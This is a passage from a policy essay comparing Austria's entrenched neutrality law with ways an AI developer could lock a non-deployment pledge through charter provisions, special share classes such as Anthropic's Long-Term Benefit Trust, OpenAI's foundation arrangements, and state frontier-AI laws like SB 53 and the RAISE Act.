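Austria also allows foreign military traffic. More than 3,000 military transports and over 5,000 NATO flights crossed the country in 2024, according to Defense News. The neutrality law bans foreign bases but does not mention transit.

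The argument has since spread to arms exports. In a press release on 30 November, the Freedom Party attacked the foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, for wanting an open debate on looser export rules (FPÖ 2026). The party called this a direct contradiction of the constitution. In June the Green member David Stögmüller had accused the same party of pressing for easier arms exports in committee.

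### The Freedom Party's attempt to harden the law

In 2026 the Freedom Party proposed two amendments that would have made the promise stricter. The first, motion 698/A, was aimed at the override. On 25 February, Schilchegger and Fürst (2026), in *Bundesverfassungsgesetz, mit dem das Bundes-Verfassungsgesetz geändert wird (Neutralitätsschutz-Novelle)*, proposed adding a paragraph to Article 23j that would make it unlawful for Austria to consent to any EU decision obliging it to act against its neutrality. In the explanatory note, they concede that, on the prevailing view, the constitution now leaves this to political discretion, and they ask for a referendum on the amendment.

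Motion 856/A would have changed the 1955 law itself. The Nationalrat's *Bundesverfassungsgesetz, mit dem das Bundesverfassungsgesetz vom 26. Oktober 1955 über die Neutralität* (2026) contains a new paragraph that would stop Austria from lending to a country at war, buying its bonds or helping to finance it in any other way, including through the EU. The paragraph exempts economic relations that predate the war and rest on reciprocity. Stögmüller objected that this would cut off Ukraine while Austria went on paying for Russian gas.

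The lower house gave 856/A its first reading on 11 June and sent it to the constitutional committee. APA-OTS's *Verfassungsausschuss vertagt FPÖ-Anträge zur Neutralität und für Neuwahlen* (2026) reports that the three governing parties voted on 22 October to postpone both motions. This leaves the motions formally pending and spares the majority a vote against protecting neutrality. The Nationalrat's minutes for 12 December of the previous year (2025) record a complaint that the governing parties and the Greens had, unusually, voted down a five-point neutrality plan in committee.

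In the October meeting, Agnes Sirkka Prammer of the Greens said that the law already contained what 698/A proposed, since Austria may not consent to measures that violate its neutrality. Scherak agreed. Their claim is hard to reconcile with the prevailing view of Article 23j, unless they meant that nothing the article permits counts as a violation, in which case the existing rule forbids very little.

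Even if the motions had come to a vote, they would almost certainly have failed. Strengthening the law takes a two-thirds majority, as repealing it does. With every member present, the Freedom Party would need 65 votes from other parties, more than any one of them has. The rule that protects the 1955 promise therefore also makes the gap in it hard to close. A developer that entrenches a pledge with a badly drafted exception would have the same problem, because those who benefit from the exception may have enough votes to keep it.

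### When repeal might have passed on a simple majority

The best evidence that the two-thirds rule helped protect neutrality comes from the early 2000s. The People's Party and the Freedom Party governed together, and according to Bußjäger both were rather critical of keeping neutrality. After the 2002 election they had 97 of the 183 seats. That was enough to repeal an ordinary statute, so neutrality would have depended on their restraint if it had rested on one. But they were 25 seats short of the two-thirds required to repeal a constitutional law, so they needed the Social Democrats' votes.

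From June 2003 to January 2005, a 71-member convention tried to draft a new constitution. Its committee on neutrality could not agree. Some members wanted to keep neutrality for the time being, while others thought that Article 23f had already overridden at least part of it. A third group wanted to allow combat missions only with a UN mandate. The convention's leaders agreed only to carry the neutrality law over unchanged.

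Bußjäger suggests that this may have been a concession to the Social Democrats, whose votes any new constitution would have needed. He also thinks the leaders were thinking of public opinion, and that critics of neutrality could give way because Article 23f already let Austria take part in the EU's foreign policy. Only the first of these reasons depends on the two-thirds rule. Even if a simple majority had been enough, the governing parties might have left neutrality alone, as parties did whenever voters objected.

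Still, for several years the rule gave the opposition a veto that an ordinary statute would not have. The Freedom Party criticized neutrality while in government and now wants to strengthen it, so a founder choosing who should guard a pledge cannot assume that today's supporters will still support it in twenty years.

### Finland, Sweden and Ireland

Russia's invasion of Ukraine put every non-aligned country in Europe under pressure at once, which allows a rough comparison.

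| Country | Legal basis of non-alignment in 2022 | Relation to NATO since then |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Constitutional law of 1955, narrowed by Article 23j | Outside |
| Finland | Policy, with no constitutional ban on alliances | Joined in 2023 |
| Sweden | Policy, with no constitutional ban on alliances | Joined in 2024 |
| Ireland | Mostly policy; the constitution bars joining an EU common defence | Outside |

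In the Austrian debate of 1955, Toncic-Sorinj said that Sweden could give up its neutrality at any time because it was only a policy. He was right, and Sweden did so almost seventy years later. Finland and Sweden had no neutrality law to repeal, so they could give up neutrality as soon as their governments and parliaments wanted to.

Ireland is a difficult case for the view that law kept Austria neutral. Irish voters added the clause on EU defence in 2002, and only another referendum can remove it. But the clause does not mention NATO, and Ireland has stayed out of the alliance anyway.

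The comparison is too small to prove much. Suppose the law made no difference and two of these four countries, picked at random, were going to join NATO. Three of the six possible pairs leave out Austria, so it had a 50% chance of staying out anyway. Adding Switzerland improves the comparison slightly, because its constitution requires a popular vote before it can join an organisation for collective security. Three of the ten possible pairs among five countries leave out both Austria and Switzerland, so the chance of both staying out is 30%.

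The evidence is weaker than even this suggests, because Finland and Sweden coordinated their decisions and applied to NATO on the same day. Geography also explains the pattern about as well as law does. Finland has a long border with Russia and Sweden lies across the Baltic from it, whereas NATO members surround most of Austria, and Ireland is an island in the Atlantic. Austria's foreign minister has said that neutrality alone does not protect the country. Its neighbours probably do, which makes the promise to stay neutral easy to keep.

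Austria and Switzerland are a closer comparison on UN membership, because Austria modelled its neutrality on Switzerland's. The Austrian government decided for itself that neutrality allowed membership, whereas Swiss leaders had to ask the voters, who clearly rejected membership in 1986 and accepted it only in 2002. The need for popular consent delayed Swiss membership, which the government already wanted, by sixteen years. Circumstances helped end the delay, though, since the Cold War was over by the second vote.

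## Whether a company can lock its own charter

The Swiss government could not take the country into the UN until the voters agreed. A company can give up control of a decision in much the same way, by writing a rule into its charter and requiring other people's consent to change it. Delaware is the *host state* of both Anthropic and OpenAI, meaning the state whose law creates and governs them, so Delaware law largely determines how firm such a rule could be.

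### How a Delaware company amends its charter

Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, only the board can propose a change to the charter, by adopting a resolution that sets out the change and declares it advisable. The shareholders then vote, and the change needs a majority of all outstanding voting shares. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 242*, a teaching text, likens the charter to a constitution because the company can always amend it, but only if the board and shareholders both agree.

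A pledge in the charter is harder to drop than a published policy because shareholders must vote to change the charter. If the company has many small shareholders, the board needs weeks to call a meeting and win the vote. The change may take only an afternoon if the founders hold most of the votes, because Delaware lets shareholders act by signing a written consent unless the charter forbids it.

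The charter can also require more than a majority, such as two thirds or 80% of the shares, to change the pledge. Under Delaware law, that requirement can itself be removed only by the same greater vote, so a simple majority can't repeal it first and then repeal the pledge.

Delaware measures the vote on a charter amendment against all outstanding shares, whereas Austria counts only votes cast, so a Delaware shareholder who doesn't vote has in effect voted no. Under a two-thirds rule, if only 60% of the shares vote, an amendment fails even if every voter supports it. On paper this makes the company's lock stronger than Austria's, but it also makes a mistaken pledge harder to remove.

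A separate *class vote* can also make a charter harder to amend. Companies can issue several classes of shares with different rights, and when an amendment would harm the powers, preferences or special rights of one class, the holders of that class must approve it separately. The courts read this protection narrowly. Fox Corporation has one class of shares with votes and another with almost none, and in 2022 its board proposed an amendment to shield the company's officers from some lawsuits. Holders of the non-voting shares argued they were losing a right and should have their own vote. The Delaware courts disagreed in 2024, because the ability to sue officers was not a special right of that class.

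A general pledge in the charter, such as "the company will not release models of this kind", probably wouldn't give any class of shareholders a veto over its removal. To create a veto, the developer would have to attach the pledge to a particular share, for instance by creating a single share whose holder must consent before the company releases such a model or changes the rule. An amendment removing that power would harm the share's special rights, so its holder would have to agree. The developer can also give the share to someone with no stake in the profits.

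### What benefit-corporation status requires

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a form that Delaware introduced in 2013. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. For Anthropic, that benefit is developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

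The duty to balance is easy to satisfy. A director's decision passes if it is informed, free of personal interest, and not so bad that nobody of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. A board would probably pass this test whether it released a powerful model to stay ahead of a careless rival or held the model back. Directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. The company must report on its progress to shareholders every two years, against standards its own board has chosen. Anthropic goes further by promising to publish a report every year, but in its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) the company still defines what counts as success.

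The benefit corporation form permits directors to consider more than shareholders' financial interests. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis, who says Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that the directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum. Directors of a benefit corporation could have weighed other things besides the price. This freedom helps a board that wants to keep an expensive pledge and fears its shareholders, but it doesn't prevent a board from dropping a pledge.

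Shareholders can sue over the balancing duty if they hold at least 2% of the company's shares. In a listed company, they need only 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before Anthropic's listing, 2% would have been worth $30 billion. Going public therefore opened these suits to thousands of investors, although they would usually lose because the test is easy for directors to meet.

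A company can also give up its status as a public benefit corporation. Delaware's original law required approval from two thirds of the outstanding shares. Section 363 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still required special votes for certain amendments and mergers. Delaware removed the special rules in 2020, and Section 363 in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) covers only mergers with nonprofits. The board and a simple majority shareholder vote can now end the status, unless the company's charter requires more.

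Elon Musk's AI company xAI appears to have dropped its benefit corporation status without announcing it. The company was set up in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, and CNBC reported in August 2025 that state records showed it had ended that status by May 2024. Musk was suing OpenAI at about that time for abandoning its nonprofit mission. The change did not remove any specific safety promise, because benefit status had never included one. But outsiders who thought the status mattered went on believing xAI had it for more than a year after it ended.

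### Articles that all the members can change

British law deals with entrenchment more openly. Shareholders can ordinarily change a British company's rules, called its *articles of association*, by a *special resolution*, which requires 75% of the votes. Section 22 of the Companies Act 2006 lets the articles set a stricter requirement for changing chosen provisions, such as 90% of the votes or the consent of a named person.

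Under the same section, entrenchment never prevents a change that all the members agree to or that a court orders. Suppose a developer's articles allowed its pledge to be amended only with a safety charity's consent. The members could still unanimously amend the pledge without that consent, unless the charity held a share. Even a single share would make the charity a member, so a unanimous decision would need its agreement.

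A high voting threshold may matter little when a company has only one owner. Alphabet, Google's parent, wholly owns the British company at the core of Google DeepMind through other companies in the group, so it could satisfy a clause requiring 99% of the votes on its own. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for more independence from Google, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the talks had ended without success.

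Delaware law has no equivalent provision about unanimous members, and shareholders cannot amend the charter unless the board proposes the amendment. The practical difference is small, because shareholders who all agree can usually replace the board. But Delaware lets a charter give votes to bondholders as well as shareholders. A developer could in principle sell a safety charity or a large customer a bond that carried a vote only on the pledge.

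### Anthropic's special shares

Anthropic has used share classes more inventively than any other large developer. Its *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, up to 49.9% of the vote | Yes |
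| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the nearest thing to an outside guardian. It has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company, and it chooses four of the company's seven directors. In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the trustees include former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, and that one seat was empty in October. The trust's share never expires, and it carries no right to any money,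 so the trustees have nothing to gain from a rise in its value.

But the trust has no veto over a release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic expressly denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. The trust can choose directors who care about a pledge and replace them if it is dissatisfied, but this is slow compared with a launch. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even though the trust already existed.

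The trust's appointees can also lose their board majority when one of the trust's seats is empty. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous author loops (2026) examined the charter in force before the share sale. One of the trust's four board seats had been empty since May, leaving three trust appointees and three other directors, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trust prolonged the loss of its majority by not filling the seat sooner.

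Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described the trust in 2023 as an experiment. Large enough supermajorities of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent, and the required majorities would rise as the trust gained power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that outsiders could not judge the trust while its details stayed private. If two large investors could assemble the votes, they could end the trust's oversight whenever they wanted.

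Under the charter that loops examined, converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent and supermajorities of several other classes, so shareholders could not abolish it on their own. Any way of overruling the trustees therefore had to be in the trust agreement, as loops recognized. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic published that agreement with its October filing. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from a close reading of the filing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the founders and the employees can overrule the trust if they act together.

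So the body that can release Anthropic from its guardian consists of people who work there or founded it. That's better than leaving the decision to Amazon and Google. Employees have sometimes cared more about safety than investors have, and Google's employees forced its weapons pledge in 2018. But employees normally own ordinary shares too, and the company decides whom it employs. Rijo adds that they forfeit their special voting stock if they join a competitor, even if they resigned in protest.

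The founders can decide general matters without any other shareholder's support. Lichtenberg puts their holdings at about 240 million ordinary shares each, or about 10% of the company's roughly 17 billion shares for all seven, but their single Class F share gives them 50.1% of the vote. According to the filing, public investors "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

If Anthropic wrote a non-deployment pledge into its charter and left repeal to a general vote of this kind, the strength of the lock would depend on how many Class A votes the founders needed beyond their own 50.1%.

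| Vote required for repeal | Class A votes the founders would need |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | None |
| Two thirds | 33% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 60% |
| 90% | 80% |

Austria's two-thirds rule would hardly restrain the founders. They own at least a tenth of the Class A shares, so they would need less than a quarter of the class from other holders. A developer with a controlling founder therefore can't expect the rule to work as it does in Austria. An 80% rule would be far stronger, and perhaps too strong. If holders of only 60% of the Class A shares voted, practically all of them would have to vote yes.

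The founders' control will end at some point. The Class F share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the board will then split into three groups serving three-year terms, an old defence against hostile takeovers. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, but thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Someone relying on a pledge would have to consider the founders' wishes in 2026, but perhaps those of the trustees, who elect one another, in 2040.

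### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a charity, and a charity's managers may not simply turn its assets into a private business. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object, and both asked for concessions in return.

*As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's commercial company is a benefit corporation and that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of it. A memorandum with California's attorney general confirms that the foundation appoints and removes every director. It also gives the foundation's Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. On questions of safety and security, the terms agreed with Delaware require directors to consider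 only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests, a much stricter duty than the usual one of balancing the two.

OpenAI's structure comes closer to a lock on deployment than anything in Anthropic's, because a named body can block the release of a particular model. OpenAI also made a promise to an outside authority that might enforce it. Austria had avoided making such a promise by keeping neutrality out of the State Treaty.

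The committee can stop a release but has no obligation to. Under OpenAI's procedures, staff advise on a model's risks and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the decision, so the committee can stop a release only by overruling that decision. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it was "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, which partly answers this concern. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, also serves only on that board and attends the commercial board's meetings without a vote.

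A rival cannot easily copy the arrangement. The attorneys general had leverage because OpenAI needed their permission to restructure a charity. Anthropic was a company from the start and needed no such permission, so no official had similar leverage to seek commitments from it.

### Buying out the people who object

Owners can escape a charter clause in four ways. They can all agree to drop it, move the company to another state, move the model or the staff to another company, or get the host state to change the law.

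Unanimity is a danger even in a company with thousands of shareholders, because one buyer can acquire all the shares. In a Delaware merger, a majority of the shares can usually approve a deal that forces everyone else to sell for cash, which leaves the buyer as the only shareholder. In Britain, a bidder who acquires 90% of the shares it bid for can compel the remaining holders to sell.

Shareholders who want to repeal a pledge may be able to do so by buying a few more votes. For example, a company might be worth \$900 billion with its pledge and \$1,000 billion without it, and repeal might require two thirds of the shares. If holders of 60% want repeal and the rest oppose it, the first group needs another 6.7% of the shares, which would cost \$60 billion at the market price. At a 50% premium, they would spend \$90 billion on shares worth about \$67 billion after repeal. They would lose \$23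 billion on the purchase, but their existing shares would gain \$60 billion. On these invented figures, they would profit at any premium up to about 110%.

The purchase fails only if people holding more than a third of the company refuse to sell at such prices. Some might refuse if they had bought shares to protect the pledge. Pension funds and other institutions would find it hard to refuse, because they often have a duty to get a good price for their clients.

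Shareholders can legally sell their shares and the votes attached to them, so someone who wants the charter changed could buy those votes. An Austrian member of parliament who sold a vote on neutrality would be committing a crime, and could not transfer the seat to the buyer anyway. Schelling's house buyer had the same problem as the company, because the seller could pay the third party to call off the bet. Anthropic's design handles this better than an ordinary charter does, because the trustees have nothing to sell and outsiders who bought every Class A share would still have only 49.9% of the vote.

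### Moving the company to another state

A Delaware company can adopt a new charter by converting into a company of another state. Until 2022, conversion required the consent of every shareholder. Delaware then lowered the requirement to a majority of the outstanding shares.

The charter of The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, required a two-thirds vote to amend certain provisions. In 2024 its board proposed converting it into a Nevada company by a simple majority vote. A shareholder sued, arguing, according to the Delaware Courts, that the higher vote should apply because the new Nevada charter would contain terms inconsistent with the protected ones. The court agreed with the company that conversion and amendment are separate procedures, and that a clause about one does not govern the other unless it says so.

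The two-thirds clause still protected the shareholders against amendment, but a simple majority could remove the substance of that protection. Similarly, Article 23j narrowed the effect of Austria's neutrality law without changing its text.

Better drafting can close this route. In a 1998 case involving the company Avatex, the Delaware Supreme Court held that a class of shareholders was entitled to vote on a merger because the charter protected them from harmful changes "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". A developer's clause should likewise name amendment, merger, conversion and the transfer of assets, and apply the same threshold to each, since the developer's successors could use any procedure it omits.

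### Moving the model or the staff

A charter binds only the company that adopts it, so a developer that has promised not to release a model may be able to license it to an affiliate or partner that hasn't made the same promise. Delaware requires a shareholder vote when a company sells all or substantially all of its assets, but a developer that licenses a single model keeps its own copy and most of its business, so a court might well find that no vote was needed.

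When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, Fortune (2026) recounts, it agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule the parent company to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli settlements in the occupied territories. The following year Unilever sold the Israeli business to its local licensee, who kept selling there. The independent directors went to court but failed to block the sale, so they kept their powers but could not use them over the Israeli business.

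A Harvard paper that Fortune discusses draws nearly the opposite lesson from the company, warning of a "Ben & Jerry's risk" in which guardians of a mission harm investors and defeat the mission as well. Both lessons can be right, because guardians who use their power clumsily give the owner a reason to bypass them, and Unilever found a way to do so that their agreement had not covered.

Anthropic has foreseen some of this. Its charter before the share sale required the company to tell the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model. The trust's directors could then try to stop the transfer. Advance notice is much weaker than a veto, but a secret licence to an affiliate would have broken the charter. A pledge could go further and cover any transfer of the model's weights, as well as anything another company builds from them.

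A charter cannot keep employees from leaving. OpenAI's board had full legal power to dismiss Altman, and did so in November 2023. Microsoft then offered jobs to him and to anyone who wanted to follow, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept. Altman was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The board said he had not been candid with it, and a later review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than a dispute about safety. But the same thing could happen to a board that refused to release a model. If the staff can rebuild the model at a rival within a year, the directors may be left in control of a company with no staff.

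### What Delaware can change

Section 394 of Delaware's corporation law lets the legislature amend or repeal that law "at the pleasure of the General Assembly". It also makes the law and all its amendments part of every Delaware company's charter, even though the company's owners did not write them.

American states began to reserve such powers after the Supreme Court's decision in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* in 1819. New Hampshire had tried to take over a private college by rewriting its charter. The court held that the charter was a contract and that the Constitution forbade the state to impair it. Justice Story wrote in a separate opinion that a state could avoid this limit by reserving the right to make changes when it granted a charter, and states followed his suggestion.

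The 2020 change to benefit corporations shows that the reserved power can remove a protection without a shareholder vote. This could happen to a company that had relied on the statute's two-thirds rule instead of writing the figure into its own charter. A developer can avoid this particular risk by writing its own threshold into its charter.

Spelling out a stricter voting rule in the charter may not be enough, because the law can change. One company's charter let holders of a majority of all outstanding shares vote to increase its number of shares. The board announced that it would count only the votes cast, relying on a newer, easier rule in the statute. In the suit that followed, recorded by the Delaware Courts, a shareholder argued that the charter's stricter wording should govern. Since August 2026, the Delaware Code has favoured the easier rule in most such disputes. A clause like this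 one now counts as requiring a higher vote only if it expressly opts out of the new rule or requires more than the old one did. The amendment makes no exception for clauses written years earlier.

In this technical reform about share numbers, the legislature changed what words in existing charters mean without altering the words. Nobody designed the reform to weaken a promise to the public. Another bill could change the meaning of a safety pledge in the same way, even if its drafters had never heard of the pledge.

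Delaware's constitution offers some protection. The legislature may not amend a single company's charter by special act, so it would have to pass a rule for companies in general. It also needs two thirds of the members of each chamber to amend the corporation law, or 28 of 41 representatives and 14 of 21 senators. That is stricter than Austria's rule, which counts only the votes cast in one chamber.

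The threshold has not made the law hard to change. Delaware amends it nearly every year, usually with little opposition, because lawyers propose the changes and the state earns a large part of its budget from the companies that choose to register there. Those companies can leave, as Tesla's shareholders voted to do in 2024, moving to Texas after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package. The following year Delaware made it easier for controlling shareholders to protect their deals from lawsuits, partly to discourage other companies from leaving. A large developer that wanted a general rule loosened would need to make only a mild threat to leave.

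Austria's parliament could change the neutrality law or the rule for amending it, but no other government could do either. A developer that locks its charter relies on Delaware law, which the state can change. The developer's best protection is that a hostile change would have to be general enough to affect thousands of other companies, some of which might object.

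## Whether a legislature could supply the lock

A developer that doubts its charter will protect its pledge might ask for a law that does so directly. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the safety frameworks that developers publish, and the European Union has a code of practice on them. These rules can hold a company accountable for breaking its framework, but they leave the company largely free to change it.

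### Promises that bind until the company rewrites them

California's *SB 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks from their most powerful models. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework for up to $1 million per violation. A non-deployment pledge in such a framework would therefore be legally binding, which Google's weapons pledge never was.

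The developer can still rewrite the framework without anyone's approval. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could drop a pledge on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and explain the change weeks later. Outsiders might find out sooner, because by the day it releases a new model the developer must publish a report that includes what it did to follow its framework. But a rival that learned of the change on release day would have had no advance warning.

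California's SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but the law did not prevent the change. Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Even if the promise had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could have dropped it by publishing the new text and its reasons, as it did for the voluntary policy.

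Raising the fine, even to a ruinous level, would not change this, because a company may lawfully delete a pledge before breaking it. The current maximum of $1 million is trivial for a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, which takes in that much about every ten minutes.

New York briefly had a stricter law. The original RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It also required a yearly independent audit. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that an amended version, signed on 27 March, removed both requirements and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

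The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the original article and copies California's 30-day rule for changing a framework. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original was due to take effect ninety days after becoming law, so its ban on dangerous deployments could have been in force for little more than a week before the amendment removed it. Hochul had signed the original only because lawmakers agreed to amend it, so the repeal did not reflect a change of mind after an election.

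Illinois has brought back the audit requirement in an act that the governor signed on 6 July. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the act as the first in any state to require annual audits of large developers. The audit and framework duties begin on 1 January 2028, according to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An audit can make it harder for a company to depart from its framework in secret, but the company could still openly adopt a weaker one.

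The EU goes further in one respect. Its AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Providers can use a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), to show that they comply. Each signatory writes and updates its own framework, but the code requires it to keep the framework at least "state-of-the-art" and to record how and why it made each change. The signatory must also give the AI Office, the EU's regulator, an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming an update.

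Under this minimum standard, a signatory cannot simply exchange a careful framework for a careless one. But the standard protects the quality of the company's risk management, not any particular promise. A company could replace a flat ban on releasing a certain model with a thorough procedure for deciding whether to release it, and that procedure might well count as state of the art. The company also writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

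A signatory can also leave. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that opts out of a chapter can no longer use that chapter to demonstrate compliance. It must still comply with the AI Act by other means, but the Act does not require it to keep its old pledges.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | What a developer must do to weaken its framework |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days |
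| New York, amended RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days |
| EU code, safety chapter | Voluntary, published in July 2025 | Stay at least state of the art, record the reasons, notify the AI Office within five business days |

Stricter bills have had little success in America. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which, like the first version of the RAISE Act, would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but its sponsors dropped the requirement to reduce opposition, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became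 law. This pattern is a bad sign for a developer that wants a legislature to hold it to more than its competitors already do.

### How Washington could displace state law

Under the American constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. SB 53 contains a clause to this effect, but the rule would apply without it. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 in which President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order cannot cancel a state statute by itself. Either agencies have to persuade a court that an existing federal law or constitutional rule overrides the statute, or Congress has to pass a new law.

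Several members of Congress have tried to write such a lock into law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a June draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the draft's wording could displace the frontier laws of all three states. In July the two introduced a narrower bill, which Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents as a single national standard for transparency, audits and reports of catastrophic risk.

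In September, senators were drafting a stronger measure. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would override state AI laws but also let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

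A government power to block a model's release would not entrench anyone's pledge, because the government could block a model whose developer had promised nothing and decline to block one whose developer was breaking its pledge. But it would give someone outside the company a veto over a particular release, which SB 53 does not do.

### Why one legislature cannot bind the next

California could amend SB 53 to require a regulator's consent before a developer weakens its framework. This would supply the amendment rule that the developer's own policy lacks. But California passed SB 53 by simple majority and could repeal the new rule the same way, with 41 of 80 votes in the Assembly, 21 of 40 in the Senate and the governor's signature.

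Legislators might add a clause that lets only a two-thirds majority repeal the rule. By long tradition, American courts do not enforce such clauses in ordinary statutes. In 1810 Chief Justice John Marshall accepted as a general principle that "one legislature cannot abridge the powers of a succeeding legislature". A simple majority can therefore ignore the clause, or repeal it before repealing the rule. A supermajority clause in a company's charter works because Delaware's statute ranks above the charter and protects it. A legislature's clause would need similar protection from a constitution, the only law that ranks above a legislature.

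In 2019 Britain's Parliament got around a supermajority rule it had set for itself. A 2011 law required the government to win the votes of two thirds of the House of Commons, or 434 members, to call an early election. On 28 October Boris Johnson's government got 299. The next day it introduced a short bill that set an election date regardless of the 2011 law. The Commons passed it with 438 votes, enough to satisfy the old rule, but the bill needed only a simple majority.

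The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule rejected the American rule in *Legislative Entrenchment* (2002). They argued that nothing in the constitution's text forbids a statute from limiting its own repeal, and noted that legislatures routinely constrain their successors in other ways, such as through debts and contracts. If a majority may commit the country to thirty years of interest payments, it is hard to see why it may not pass a law that a later legislature can repeal only with a 60% vote. A legislature with this power could also make promises that people would believe, which is the benefit Schelling saw in a company's "right" to be sued.

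The law professors John C. Roberts and Erwin Chemerinsky replied in 2003 that entrenchment would let a temporary majority put its policies beyond the reach of later elections, and would in effect amend the constitution without the difficult procedure the constitution requires. In *Symmetric Entrenchment* (2003), John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport accepted supermajority rules in principle, but thought a legislature should need the same supermajority to adopt an entrenched rule as its successors would need to repeal it. Otherwise, if repeal required 60%, a 51% majority could impose a policy that a later 59% majority could not remove.

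Austria's neutrality law passes this last test, but a simple Californian majority that tried to give SB 53 the same protection would fail it.

The comparison with contracts is also weaker than Posner and Vermeule need. When the American government breaks a contract by changing the law, it usually has to pay damages, but it keeps the new law. The Supreme Court ruled this way in 1996, after Congress withdrew accounting rules that regulators had promised to those who rescued failing banks. A state could likewise sign a contract with a developer, promising never to repeal the law that protects the developer's pledge. But the developer would be the one entitled to sue over a repeal, and a developer that wanted to release its model would welcome the repeal.

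Posner and Vermeule may be right that the constitution permits a statute to entrench itself, but courts have not adopted their view. A rival deciding today whether to hold back therefore cannot count on a judge to enforce such a statute.

An ordinary statute can still be hard to repeal. Repealing a federal law requires the approval of both chambers and normally the president, and 60 of the 100 senators usually have to agree before a bill can come to a vote. Divided government could therefore protect a pledge written into federal law for years. But the 60-vote threshold is only the Senate's own practice, and simple majorities removed it for most appointments in 2013 and for Supreme Court justices in 2017.

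### Locks that ordinary legislators cannot open

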